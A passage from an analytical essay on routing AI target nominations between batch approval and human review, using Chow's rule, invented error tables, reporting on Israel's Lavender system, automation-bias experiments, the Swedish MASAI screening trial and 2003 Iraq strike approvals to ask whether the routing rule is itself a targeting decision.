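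*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* reports a similar problem in medicine, using cancer images from a hospital system that had supplied none of the training data. As conditions moved further from the training data, the classifiers became "over-confidently wrong". Neither study used military targets, so their percentages do not carry over to a battlefield, but both are evidence against relying on a model's own confidence to show that conditions have changed. A staff would need another warning, such as a novelty test or a fresh set of checked nominations from the area where it is fighting.

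### Unequal errors within the batch

A low average error rate can hide a high rate for one group of people or places. Suppose a batch contains 450 nominations from a desert that the training pictures covered well and 50 from a farming valley that they hardly covered, with five errors in each group. The error rate is 2% for the whole batch but 10% for the valley.

Sending uncertain cases to a reviewer does not reliably close gaps in accuracy between groups. According to *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025), a reject option can widen those gaps, and may even lower accuracy for the group that already had the worst results. Uncertainty tends to concentrate in groups with little training data, so more of the valley's nominations would go to reviewers, but those left in the batch could still be wrong more often than the desert's.

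Wolf gives an example of how training data can do this. Suppose nearly all the fighters in the data belong to one ethnic group and nearly all the civilians to another. The software may learn to associate the fighters' dress or appearance with being a target. If the force then uses the software where civilians belong to the same group as the fighters, it may wrongly mark many of those civilians as targets with high confidence. Staff could discover this only by measuring the error rate separately for each area and population.

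### Confidence in a type and confidence in lawful status

A vision model's score usually refers to a label such as "lorry". The p in Chow's rule has to be the chance that the nomination is a lawful target. For a class that depends on function, the two can be far apart:

chance of a lawful target = chance that the label is right × chance that an object with that label is a lawful target

Suppose a model identifies an object as a lorry with 98% confidence, and 60% of the lorries on that road carry ammunition. The chance that the object is a lawful target is 0.98 × 0.6, or about 59%. An object identified as a rocket launcher with 93% confidence is much more likely to be a lawful target, because almost every real launcher is a military objective. Yet a 95% threshold would send the launcher to a reviewer and leave the lorry in the batch.

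Better cameras would raise the 98% but not the 60%, which can improve only if somebody finds out what the lorry is carrying. A confidence trigger for such a class would need either a score for function or a rule that sends every nomination in the class to individual review.

The problem is worse when the label refers to a person's status, because the score then depends on whom the developers counted as a member when they trained the model. Human Rights Watch (2024) examined a presentation that an Israeli intelligence officer gave in February 2023 about a tool for finding suspected militants. The tool used positive-unlabelled learning, a method that uses a set of known or suspected members to identify similar people in a large population of unconfirmed status. A high score means that someone resembles the people in the original set. If that set included civilians who worked for the same organisation,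 similar civilians would also score highly.

### The reporting on Lavender

Human Rights Watch believes the officer was describing Lavender or another tool built on the same technology. Most of what the public knows about Lavender comes from +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024). The investigation, published with the magazine's Israeli sister outlet Local Call, relied on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the Gaza war. The Israeli military disputes their account.

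According to the officers, Lavender rated almost every one of Gaza's 2.3 million residents from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be active in the military wing of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. People rated above a threshold became potential targets. One senior officer, identified as B., said his unit was under constant pressure to find more targets. On days without enough people above the threshold, he said, "we attacked at a lower threshold". The system marked 37,000 people at its peak, but the number changed with the threshold. It also marked police officers and civil defence workers when the definition of an operative was broader.

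Wolf, who uses the report only as an illustration and does not vouch for it, explains why a force might lower its confidence threshold. Suppose 99% of the people who show every suspicious feature are fighters, but only half of all fighters show every feature. Requiring every feature would rarely mark a civilian but would miss half the fighters. Accepting people who show 90% of the features would find more fighters but wrongly mark more civilians.

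The reported error rate of roughly 10% comes from a check about two weeks into the war. Intelligence staff examined a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had marked and found that it was right about their affiliation with Hamas in 90% of cases. The officers said the army then approved general use of the lists and no longer required staff to look at the raw intelligence behind each name.

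Testing a random sample was sensible, but the army reportedly relied on the result for more than it could support. With a sample of 300, the margin of error from chance alone would be three or four percentage points either way. Hamas also ran Gaza's government, so a person could be affiliated with it without belonging to its military wing, and the report does not specify whether the staff checked for affiliation or military membership. A person who had worked with the data science team said the training data included employees of the Internal Security Ministry, whom he did not regard as militants.

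The 10% error rate is also an average over everyone above the threshold, and people just above it would normally be misidentified more often. If they had a 75% chance of being fighters, for example, using that threshold would mean accepting one wrongful strike, on average, to avoid four reviews. Lowering the threshold would add more such people, so the error rate from the original sample would no longer apply.

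A post from the Lieber Institute at West Point, the US military academy, combines the error rate with the 37,000 people marked and concludes that Lavender may have misidentified thousands of civilians. Ten per cent of 37,000 is 3,700. That is a fair indication of scale, but the two figures may come from different thresholds, and the 37,000 includes everyone the system marked, whether or not the army attacked them.

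B. said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm from the voice that the person was a man, since the armed groups had no women in their military wings. In Wolf's terms, this adds a feature that the software has not used, which can be a real precaution. But the check catches a mistake only when the person is a woman. B. said the most common error was that a Hamas member had given his phone to a son, an older brother or another man, which the check would miss.

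Senior commanders reportedly got closer attention. One officer argued that verifying a senior commander was worth an analyst's time, but verifying a junior militant was not. Under Chow's rule, the case for review is stronger for the junior militant. H is the same for both, because a family killed by mistake suffers the same harm whatever rank the software assigned to the man in the house. Delay matters less for the junior militant, because losing track of him for an hour sets the attacker back less than losing a commander. The officer's argument depends on how many suspected junior militants there were. Checking each of the tens of thousands would have taken more analysts than the army had or was willing to assign.

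The officers disagreed on some points. B. defended the statistical approach and said he trusted it more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. E. said mass bombing of junior militants lasted only a week or two before the army stopped it to save bombs. That account is hard to reconcile with a general approval that came two weeks into the war, and with another officer's claim that the list grew to tens of thousands some weeks later.

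### The Israeli military's account

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF, 2024) says it is "completely false" that its tools select targets autonomously or that it uses them to attack in breach of international law. It says Lavender is a database that organises and cross-references existing intelligence on members of armed groups, not a list of people whom forces may attack. By its account, a trained analyst must identify every target, an authorised intelligence officer must approve the identification, and an operational commander decides on the strike. It also says an entry in the database cannot be the sole basis for targeting anyone.

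The same statement says that Israeli procedures do not allow strikes "on a category basis" and require a separate assessment of military advantage and civilian harm for each strike. Such procedures would rule out batch approval. In a reply to the Guardian, the IDF also denied that it uses any AI system to identify militants or to predict whether a person is one.

An article in the legal journal *JUSTICE* supports this description, saying that the army uses AI only in the early intelligence phase and that officers and legal advisers later corroborate and review the results. Replying to a Washington Post investigation, the military also said that the tools had "minimized collateral damage" and made a human-led process more accurate, according to The Jerusalem Post. That is plausible, since an analyst who can compare more sources may notice more contradictions, but the military has not published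 error rates that would show it.

+972 Magazine quotes a 2023 lecture in which the head of the data science centre of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, said that his staff ranked the results and determined the threshold. The magazine added in brackets that this was the threshold for attacking a target. The officer's own words show that a ranking and a threshold existed, but not that passing the threshold was enough for a strike, and he stressed that people make the final decisions. Even so, the lecture is hard to reconcile with the army's denial that it uses AI to predict who is a militant, unless the army had stopped using that tool or used it for something else.

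It is harder to establish how long people spent on each case. The military's statements mostly describe what its procedures require, while the officers describe what they say happened under pressure. Elliott suggests in *Expedient or Reckless?* that both accounts could be right, because tools designed to support analysts became a way of approving targets once the war began. Cox, a former US military lawyer, replied below the article that Elliott had accepted anonymous claims uncritically, and that the Israeli military could equally have used the technology to reduce civilian harm.

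The Washington Post's investigation, reprinted in the NZ Herald, adds a second line of reporting, drawn from documents and more than a dozen people familiar with the systems, many of them anonymous. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a commentary from the British defence institute RUSI, concludes that outsiders cannot fully judge the claims unless Israel gives them access to the systems. Records of how long analysts spent on each nomination and how many they rejected would answer much of the question, but Israel has not published any.

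### An invented example with 1,000 nominations

The following example combines all the triggers, using invented numbers. Software nominates 1,000 targets in a day, and 60 of them are wrong, meaning that the object or person is not a lawful target. The routing rule escalates 300, including 40 of the wrong ones. The table counts each nomination once, under the first trigger it meets.

| Reason for escalation | Nominations | Wrong nominations |
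|---|---|---|
| Civilians within reach of the weapon | 90 | 5 |
| Protected site nearby | 30 | 2 |
| Low confidence or conflicting sources | 140 | 27 |
| No recent confirmation of the target's function | 40 | 6 |
| None (left in the batch) | 700 | 20 |

About 6% of the nominations flagged by the triggers for civilians and protected sites are wrong, roughly the same rate as in a random selection. These triggers are still useful because a mistake in those places would kill more people, but the confidence trigger finds most of the mistakes that are caught.

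Reviewers catch 32 (80%) of the 40 wrong nominations they see and miss eight. The batch contains another 20 that nobody has examined, so the commander approves 28 wrong targets. Better reviewers could remove at most eight of these.

At ten minutes for each review, the alternatives compare as follows.

| Procedure | Reviewer-hours | Wrong targets approved |
|---|---|---|
| Approve all 1,000 in a batch | 0 | 60 |
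| Review 300 chosen at random | 50 | about 46 |
| Review the 300 that meet a trigger | 50 | 28 |
| Review all 1,000 | about 167 | 12 |

For the same 50 hours of work, the triggers prevent more than twice as many wrong approvals as a random selection. Reviewing everything would prevent another 16 and take about 117 more hours, or a little over seven hours for each wrongful strike avoided. Whether that is too much depends on what else the analysts would be doing and how quickly the targets might move, but for targets that will still be there tomorrow, that seems like little time.

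After review, the escalated group is about as reliable as the batch. If reviewers reject no correct nominations, they approve 268, and eight of those (about 3%) are wrong. In the batch, 20 of 700 are wrong, also about 3%. A commander would therefore be mistaken to trust the batch's identifications more, although a strike in the escalated group could still endanger more bystanders.

### When review capacity sets the threshold

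Suppose the staff has only 40 reviewer-hours that day. At ten minutes each, that covers 240 cases, so 60 of the 300 escalated nominations have no reviewer. The staff could hold them until the next day, but if every day is the same, the backlog will reach 300 after five days. The staff could decline to attack them, but most of the targets lost would be valid. Or it could cut each review to eight minutes, but if reviewers then caught 70% of errors instead of 80%, the number of wrong approvals would rise from 28 to 32.

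The easiest change is to lower the confidence threshold. Suppose that moving it from 0.95 to 0.90 puts the 60 most confident of the low-confidence nominations into the batch, and four of them are wrong. The batch then has 24 errors, and reviewers miss about seven of the 36 errors in the nominations they still check one by one. That makes 31 wrong approvals, three more than before, and the queue is cleared. But the change also halves the value the rule puts on a wrongful strike, from 20 reviews to ten, because of a shortage of analysts and without anyone deciding that a wrongful strike matters less.

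A shortage of reviewers is a reasonable defence of the lower threshold. Each review then takes time from another case that may need it more, and Chow's rule accounts for this by giving a lower threshold. The defence is weaker if the shortage results from the command's own choices, such as how many analysts it employs or how many targets it wants to attack each day.

Elliott tried to estimate review capacity in Gaza from public figures. The Israeli air force announced that it had struck 3,600 targets in the first 100 hours of its campaign, or 36 an hour. He guessed that about ten military lawyers were on duty at any time and thought it implausible that so few could review the targets carefully. If one lawyer reviewed each target, each review could have lasted about 17 minutes. That could be enough for a known launch site but far too little for a family home, so Elliott's conclusion depends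 on the mix of targets and on how many of them staff had examined before the war.

Cox objected that lawyers do not have to review every target file and cannot always do so in a large war. He also said that in thousands of such reviews he very often found problems that non-specialists would have missed, and that raising them prevented civilian deaths on several occasions. His experience supports reserving specialists for the cases most likely to contain such problems, provided the triggers can identify those cases.

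### One stale source behind every trigger

Several triggers, like several sources, help most when they fail for different reasons. Suppose that in the invented example one old database supplies each building's recorded function, the no-strike list and the number of residents, and that developers also used it to label the model's training pictures. Suppose also that 20 of the 40 wrong nominations the triggers caught before are buildings whose use has changed since the database was last updated. One is a former barracks that now houses families. It meets no trigger, because the database gives it a military function and no civilian residents, and the model confidently labels it a barracks after training on similar buildings with that label.

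| | Separate, current sources | One stale source |
|---|---|---|
| Nominations escalated | 300 | 280 |
| Wrong nominations among them | 40 | 20 |
| Errors reviewers catch | 32 | 16 |
| Wrong nominations in the batch | 20 | 40 |
| Wrong targets approved | 28 | 44 |

The second day would look better to the staff because reviewers would have fewer cases and would reject about 6% of them instead of 11%. A commander short of analysts might take this as evidence that the triggers were too strict and loosen them, even though the batch now contained twice as many errors.

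Errors in mobile-phone data could make several triggers fail in the same way. B. described an error in which a Hamas member gives his phone to his brother. The rating may still be based on the phone's history, and the tool that reportedly alerted officers when a target came home also tracked phones. Press reports also say that officers estimated the number of civilians in a building mainly from phone use. A full house could therefore look nearly empty if the phones inside had no charge. Human Rights Watch warns that phone data became less accurate in Gaza as people changed devices and lost the electricity to charge them.

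A reviewer who rechecked the phone records would find that they all agreed. RUSI recommends confirming an identification with other kinds of intelligence, such as human sources. Here, somebody would have to use a recent photograph or a witness to establish who was carrying the phone before the nomination could count as confirmed.

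## How reviewers behave when targets arrive sorted by risk

Supporters of the hybrid expect reviewers to judge hard cases better once batch approval handles the easy ones. In the invented example with 1,000 nominations, reviewers were assumed to catch 80% of the errors they saw. The real figure would depend partly on how sorting changes the way people review a case, and no published experiment appears to have measured that with military targets. The nearest evidence comes from an aircraft-identification task for American cadets and from breast-cancer screening in Sweden, where software sorted the X-rays of more than 50,000 women by risk.

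### Automation bias, labels and rare errors

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine more than its accuracy justifies. *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) distinguishes errors of commission, in which a person follows wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the machine gave no warning. Batch approval encourages errors of omission because a commander who sees no warning may assume that nothing is wrong. Individual review encourages errors of commission because the reviewer starts from the software's claim that the object is a target.

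A "low-risk" label could make people look less closely at the batch. The commander who signs, an analyst who makes spot checks and a crew that confirms the target before firing would all know that the nomination had met no trigger for escalation. Escalating a nomination may make a reviewer more suspicious, but it may also narrow what the reviewer checks. If the software escalated a launcher because of the clinic next door, the reviewer will probably study the clinic and may assume the launcher was identified correctly.

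People also tend to miss things that rarely appear. In the invented example, one in 35 nominations in the batch group is wrong, compared with two in 15 in the escalated group. A reviewer looking through the batch would see long runs of correct nominations between errors.

| Effect | Prediction for the batch group | Prediction for the escalated group |
|---|---|---|
| Automation bias | The commander takes the lack of a trigger as proof that the nominations are right | Reviewers accept wrong identifications despite contrary evidence |
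| Risk label | Later checks become more cursory | Reviewers grow more suspicious, but mainly of the hazard that the trigger names |
| Missing rare errors | Spot checks overlook most of the few errors | Reviewers find a larger share of errors and reject more valid targets |

Automation bias would lead reviewers to approve too many of the escalated targets, while the other two effects could lead them to reject too many. Only an experiment can show which tendency is stronger.

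### Radiologists with a cancer-rich list

Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, ran a similar experiment with mammograms. They took 758 scans from a Stockholm hospital, half of them from women who received a cancer diagnosis within two years. Three radiologists, who did not know this proportion, read the scans without AI and then, after a six-week break, with it. Two of them read each scan and discussed any that either had flagged.

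| | Cancers caught | Healthy women cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Original screening, where cancer was rare | 61% | 98% |
| Cancer-rich list without AI | 81% | 67% |
| Cancer-rich list with AI | 75% | 86% |

Al-Bazzaz and her colleagues think the readers gradually noticed how common cancer was and became quicker to flag a scan. If targeting staff reacted the same way, reviewers of the escalated group would catch more wrong nominations but reject more valid ones. In the invented example, 260 of the 300 escalated nominations are valid. Reviewers who cleared 98% of those would reject five valid targets, while those who cleared only 67% would reject 86. A commander who noticed the losses might press the reviewers to reject fewer nominations.

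Using the AI then moved the radiologists' decisions back towards its own. An earlier study had set the AI's threshold so that it cleared healthy women about as often as an average radiologist does in ordinary screening, where cancer is rare. With its help, the readers found 16 cancers they had missed before, but missed 39 they had found without it. The first reader dropped a suspicion 66 times and the second 102 times, while together they added only six. Many of the changes were correct, but 57 of the 168 dropped suspicions concerned women who had cancer.

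A reviewer who doubts a target's identification may dismiss that doubt after seeing a high confidence score. A command could reduce this risk by hiding the score until the reviewer has recorded a first judgment.

The comparison with the original screening is less controlled than the comparison of reading with and without AI. Unlike the study's three readers, the original radiologists knew each woman's biopsy history and symptoms, and their decisions affected patients. Two of the three readers also co-wrote the paper. The AI cut the average reading time from 21 to 13 seconds but did not improve detection.

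### The West Point experiment

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave 236 West Point cadets a simple target-identification task, deciding whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the taper of its wings, the shape of the wing tips and the tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, each cadet judged ten aircraft under a time limit of ten or seven seconds, with some features partly or fully hidden in the harder rounds.

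After most answers the cadet received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could keep the answer or change it. The researchers described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing. They randomly varied the supposed source, the description and whether the advice was right, which made eight conditions. In a ninth, the cadet received no advice.

The comparison group was 702 university-educated people aged 25 or under. They came from a 2022 survey in which Horowitz and Kahn gave 9,000 adults in nine countries the same task.

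Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of the easier rounds, against 9.0% for the public. Those percentages include rounds in which the AI was right and could not mislead anyone. For rounds with wrong advice, a statistical model that adjusts for practice scores, age, sex and views of AI estimates the rates at about 8% for cadets and 18% for the public. The cadets made these errors even though they could see all the features they needed.

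The result for algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject good advice from a machine, is harder to interpret. Kahn and colleagues report rates of 44.4% for cadets and 45.1% for the public, but they count any failure to switch after correct advice as aversion. Only about half of all advice was correct, so if the 44.4% were all real rejections, the cadets would have rejected nearly nine in ten correct recommendations. That is implausible for people who had identified 77% of the practice aircraft unaided. The figure probably includes many who had already given the right answer and had no reason to change it. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that confidence in a first answer could explain some of the result.

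The descriptions of the adviser offer a rough test of how labels affect reviewers. Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as "extensively tested", while the public hardly reacted to the description. The tested adviser was wrong as often as the untested one in this experiment, although it is sensible to prefer a tested system, and Kahn and colleagues see the cadets' response as a sign of well-calibrated trust. Reviewers could trust a "low-risk" label in the same way, even if the routing rule were unreliable.

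The experiment has several limits as evidence about targeting staffs:

- The cadets were volunteers who earned a few bonus points in a course, and none was under fire or at the end of a long shift.
- The two groups took the test three years apart, and the researchers could not establish whether military training caused the difference.
- Nobody sorted the aircraft by risk, and the design could not measure errors of omission, which are the main worry for the batch group.
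- About half the advice was wrong, whereas a system that a command kept in use would usually be right.

The last limit probably makes the cadets' performance look better than it would be in service. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate aids than with aids whose accuracy varied. An accurate targeting system would make fewer mistakes, but reviewers might miss a larger share of them.

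### Training and experience

Other military studies mostly measure attitudes. Kahn and colleagues summarise work by Lushenko and Sparrow in which military participants trusted AI in principle but took a conservative view of how to use and supervise it. These attitudes do not show how often the same people would approve a wrong target. In the 2022 survey, Horowitz and Kahn found that a little knowledge of AI can bring overconfidence, which further knowledge corrects. A course that is too short could therefore make reviewers overconfident.

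Medical experiments give mixed support to the idea that expertise protects people from AI errors. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* describes nine readers who examined 20 brain scans with and without AI. When the AI marked an aneurysm that was not there, inexperienced readers rated the scan unremarkable in only seven of 30 readings, down from 19 without AI. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both with and without AI. But *Augmentation or erosion* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, includes a trial in which wrong advice misled doctors despite their training in AI.

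Sánchez also reports a possible loss of skill. In one study, doctors who had routinely used AI for colonoscopies found precancerous growths in 22.4% of patients when they worked without it, compared with 28.4% before they started using it. The study had no control group, so something else may have caused the drop. If the effect is real, analysts who leave routine identifications to software could get worse at the difficult ones, which would weaken the main argument for the hybrid.

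The artillery targeter who clicked "accept, accept, accept", in Manson's account to GZERO Media, may have shown automation bias. The account can't establish this, because nobody has said how many of the nominations he accepted were wrong, and if nearly all were right, most of his approvals were correct.

Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, warns that placing a person in front of a machine does not by itself make it safe. Human intervention can even add danger. US Navy F/A-18 pilots keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch because the flight computer sets the angle more reliably. The Navy learns within seconds whether a launch has worked, but a targeting staff may never learn whether it struck the right person. This difference limits how far a supporter of batch approval could use the example to argue that people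 should also stay out of identifications that software handles better.

### The Swedish screening trial

The best test of routing by risk is the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial. European screening programmes normally have two radiologists read every scan. MASAI randomly assigned 105,934 women in Sweden to either that procedure or one in which software determined how many radiologists would read the scan.

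In *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025), the software gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of scans at each score. One radiologist read each scan scored 1 to 9, and two read each scan scored 10. The radiologists could see the score from the start. For scores of 8 and above, the software also marked suspicious spots, which the radiologists were to display only after examining the scan themselves. For the riskiest 1% of scans, they had instructions to call the woman back unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

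Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) added the results for interval cancers in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Interval cancers are those that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnose before the next round or within two years of the last one. They are the closest available measure of what the radiologists missed.

| | AI-supported reading | Two readers for every scan |
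|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Individual readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of all cancers caught at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The workload fell by 44%, and the radiologists found 29% more cancers with about the same rate of false alarms. The difference in interval cancers could be due to chance, since the data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer to 18% more. This met the trial's standard, which allowed an increase of up to 20%. Sánchez points out that the trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer or treatment of harmless tumours.

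MASAI is strong evidence that a program can sort cases by risk and save a great deal of expert time without a measurable loss of accuracy. It is weaker evidence that experts judged the hard cases better because they could give them more attention. The software also marked suspicious spots on the scans, and those marks may explain some or all of the extra cancers detected. A trial would need a group with routing alone to separate the effect of routing from that of the marks.

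### From mammograms to targets

Every scan in MASAI had at least one human reader, while the hybrid leaves the batch group with none. MASAI's routing would assign one reviewer to each of the 700 batched nominations in the invented set of 1,000, and two to each of the 300 escalated. At ten minutes a review, that would take about 217 hours, compared with 50 for the hybrid.

Data from Norway suggest that screening would miss more cancers without the single reader. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, the software version used in MASAI gave its top score to 87.1% of the cancers that ordinary screening had found, and scores of 1 to 9 to the other 12.9%. If nobody had read the scans with those lower scores, screening would have missed about one in eight of the cancers it caught. The software also gave lower scores to 55% of interval cancers,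 although radiologists had missed those too. A programme could leave only the scans with the very lowest scores unread, which would miss fewer cancers but save less work.

Doctors also eventually learned whether most of the women had cancer. Pathologists confirmed each cancer from tissue, and a national follow-up of at least two years gave many missed cancers time to appear. The trial's designers could therefore tell whether the routing worked. After an air strike, the evidence may lie under rubble in territory the attacker does not control, and a target wrongly approved in a batch could stay in the records as a success. Without reliable follow-up, a command could not run a trial like MASAI or notice that its triggers had stopped working.

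Unlike a tumour, an enemy can learn what earns a low score and change its appearance to match. If it worked out which features trigger individual review, it could park real launchers beside clinics to slow their approval, or put decoys in open desert, where they would go into the batch and draw expensive weapons.

A false alarm in medical screening leads to more tests before any treatment, so other doctors have a chance to correct it, but a review held after a weapon has hit the wrong house can only help prevent the next error.

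### The 2003 approvals

Even a careful review protects people only if it can change the decision. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US air commanders needed approval from Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld for any strike likely to kill more than 30 civilians. Gordon (2003) reported in the New York Times article *U.S. Attacked Iraqi Defenses Starting in 2002* that commanders proposed more than 50 such strikes and that all were approved. Gordon drew on a military briefing by, and an interview with, Lieutenant General Michael Moseley, who had run the air war.

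The source is good, but later versions have altered the figures. Common Dreams' *How Many Civilian Deaths Are Acceptable* (2009), an opinion piece, quotes a written question from Senator John Kerry, who cited the same newspaper report but put the threshold at 50 deaths and asked whether the policy still applied in Afghanistan. The published record has only the word "deleted" in place of the Pentagon's answer.

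The secretary approved all fifty requests, which makes his review look like a formality. Fifty approvals in a row would be unlikely if he had been refusing much more than 6% of comparable requests. The record also fits Gersten's recollection, from a later campaign, that General Austin told him to use his own judgment.

Earlier filtering could explain the same record. Officers who know a request will reach the secretary have a reason to drop the weakest cases and reduce the expected harm in the others. Human Rights Watch's *Conduct of the Air War* quotes a senior Central Command official who described such a process. The planners began with more than 11,000 aim points, he said, and "many were thrown out, many were mitigated". They ended with a list of 24 to 28 targets with high expected civilian harm. President Bush received a briefing on them, and US forces hit 20.

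The official's numbers do not match Gordon's, but both could be correct, because one target can take several strikes and commanders may have proposed other targets after the war began. The official did not explain why four to eight of the listed targets were not attacked. Leaders may have refused them, or the war may have ended first.

The approval rate alone therefore cannot show whether escalation saved lives. Answering that would also require knowing how many strikes staffs dropped or redesigned because they expected a senior review, and any conditions the secretary attached. If most changes came before the request reached him, the threshold may have worked mainly by making planners more careful. A routing rule would lose that benefit if software sent nominations straight to reviewers, with no planner who had to defend them.

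The strikes that most troubled Human Rights Watch were 50 hurried US attacks on Iraqi leaders, which killed none of the intended targets. The attacks often relied on satellite-phone positions accurate only to within 100 metres, and four of them killed a total of 42 civilians. A Defense Department source said that Central Command had not made adequate collateral damage estimates for all the leadership strikes because it believed time was too short. A rule that escalates a strike when the estimate passes 30 civilian deaths is also unreliable if nobody has time to make a sound estimate.

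## Is the routing rule itself a targeting decision?

In the invented example with 1,000 nominations, the commander approves 28 wrong targets, and reviewers never see 20 of them. Better reviewers could do nothing about those 20, because the routing rule had already left them in the batch. This suggests that setting the rule is itself a targeting decision. The argument has four premises:

1. Nobody judges the individual nominations in the batch group.
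2. The routing rule alone determines which nominations are in that group.
3. Whoever sets the rule has to judge how many errors and how much civilian harm are acceptable.
4. That judgment gets less scrutiny than a decision to strike.

If all four are true, the outcome of some strikes depends on a choice that nobody reviews as a targeting decision.

This conclusion combines three claims: setting the rule is a decision about attacks, the people who approve strikes cannot see that decision, and nobody has reviewed it. In a batch scheme, the first could be true without the other two, because a command could show its criteria to every officer and have lawyers examine them.

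### Outcomes that depend on the rule

In the example, the routing rule changes the result for about 2% of the batch. Of the 700 batched nominations, 680 are correct, and individual review would also have approved them, assuming reviewers reject no correct nominations. The other 20 are wrong, and reviewers who catch 80% of errors would have rejected 16 of them. The routing rule therefore leads to 16 more wrongful approvals a day, or 480 over 30 such days.

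This calculation assumes that nobody checks the batched nominations later, although existing doctrine calls for a later check. Sari points out that validation deals with a target as its folder describes it, and that only positive identification just before the attack connects the folder to a real object. This later check is better at catching errors that are visible from the air than errors in the record. A pilot who sees crates of fruit on a supposed ammunition lorry can break off, but if the folder wrongly describes a block of flats as a barracks, the pilot may find exactly the building in the photograph and attack it.

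The premise that nobody judges the cases can also be wrong if people judge them in earlier checks. The argument applies fully only if software, not analysts, does most of level 1 of the collateral damage estimate.

The batch's contents depend on both the rule and data such as the outdated record of the school at Minab. People who maintain databases and train models therefore share responsibility for them. Still, whoever writes the rule chooses how far to trust those people's work, including whether to accept a ten-year-old record without question.

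The commander can remove any nomination from the batch before signing, but without opening the folders has no particular reason to remove one rather than another.

### Two identical buildings

Suppose a rule sends every nomination within 200 metres of a listed clinic to individual review. Two identical farm buildings stand 199 and 201 metres from the clinic. Software nominates both as weapons stores with the same confidence score, but a family lives in each. A reviewer examines the nearer building and notices washing on a line, so the commander rejects the nomination. The other building goes into the batch, and the attack kills the family inside.

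A defender of the rule could reply that it doesn't pick out any particular target, because the officer who chose 200 metres had never heard of either building. Any limit also separates nearly identical cases, as a minimum voting age does, and armed forces cannot work without limits.

That is a good answer to the complaint that one metre is arbitrary. But the choice of 200 metres instead of 250 still affects everyone who lives between the two. The area inside a circle grows with the square of its radius, so the wider limit would cover 56% more ground:

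(250 ÷ 200)² = 1.5625

In the invented example, 30 nominations met the protected-site trigger. If nominations were spread evenly around the sites, the wider limit would raise that number to about 47. At ten minutes each, the 17 extra reviews would take just under three hours. An officer who chooses 200 metres is deciding, perhaps rightly, that this time is better spent on something else.

Whether a routing rule picks out particular targets also depends on when someone sets it. An officer who writes the rule in peacetime cannot know which buildings it will affect. But if an officer lowers the confidence threshold while 60 nominations are waiting for individual review, the change affects identifiable targets, even if the officer never checks which ones will now skip that review.

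A rule can be acceptable even if the commander knows that some approvals will be wrong. If reviewers examined all 1,000 nominations, the commander would still approve 12 wrong targets. The legal test is whether the attacker took feasible precautions, and this is hard to apply one case at a time, as the two farm buildings show. The staff could surely have spared ten minutes for the building at 201 metres. The same is true of a building at 202 metres, and of each one after that, but reviewing all 700 batched nominations would take about 117 hours.

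Somebody therefore has to decide what is feasible for the whole group, and in a hybrid scheme they do so by setting the routing rule. This is the best reason to call the rule a targeting decision. The rule determines how much checking a nomination gets before an attack, although it does not select anyone for attack. Under Article 57, that checking is part of planning and deciding on the attack.

### A commander's threshold and a vendor's default

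Suppose two commands use the same software with a confidence threshold of 0.95. In one, the commander chose the number after seeing test results and an estimate of how many wrongful strikes it would allow. In the other, 0.95 was the vendor's default and nobody changed it. If both receive the same nominations, they put the same ones in the batch and make the same mistakes.

The example casts doubt on the premise that setting a rule requires a judgment about civilian harm. Any threshold implicitly gives wrongful strikes some weight, but a command can adopt one without anybody having considered that weight. The vendor's engineer may have chosen 0.95 because it produced the fewest errors in a test that counted every error equally, so that missing a rocket launcher was as bad as mistaking a house for one. The engineer may have regarded this as a technical convention, yet it would affect which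 houses the force attacks.

If the second command knew about the default threshold and kept it, that was a decision. If nobody in the command knew the setting existed, the threshold had the effects of a decision that nobody in the chain of command had made, so it would be more accurate to call it a missing decision than a hidden one.

The vendor's default may be better than the commander's number, since the vendor may have tested the software on thousands of pictures while the commander may have picked a figure that sounded strict. But when someone chooses the number deliberately, somebody knows the reasons for it. If snow or a new type of decoy raises the error rate, a commander who saw the original tests has a reason to ask for new ones. If the default went unnoticed, nobody may realise that there is a number to change.

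The two commands are extreme cases. A rule can also be hidden without being unreviewed, or the reverse.

| How the command sets its threshold | Can the officers who approve strikes see it? | Has anyone reviewed it as a choice about harm? |
|---|---|---|
| A senior commander sets it after legal and technical advice and circulates it | Yes | Yes |
| A senior commander does the same, but staffs see only a "low-risk" label | No | Yes |
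| A duty officer changes it during a busy shift and tells everyone | Yes | No |
| Nobody has looked at the vendor's default | No | No |

Press reports about Israel illustrate how much the level of scrutiny can vary. The reported order that let officers put up to 20 civilians at risk was a formal instruction known to the officers who used it, although the public learned of it from a newspaper. By contrast, the intelligence officer B. said his unit used a lower threshold for Lavender on days when it was short of targets. His account, which the Israeli military disputes, does not establish who approved the change or whether a lawyer saw it. The change sounds more like one made by a busy duty officer than by a senior commander.

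Only some institutions give a routing rule less scrutiny than a strike. A rule signed by a regional commander could receive more senior attention than almost any single target. But a rule also needs more scrutiny than a single strike, because one mistake in it can affect thousands of nominations.

### Rules of engagement and the commander's signature

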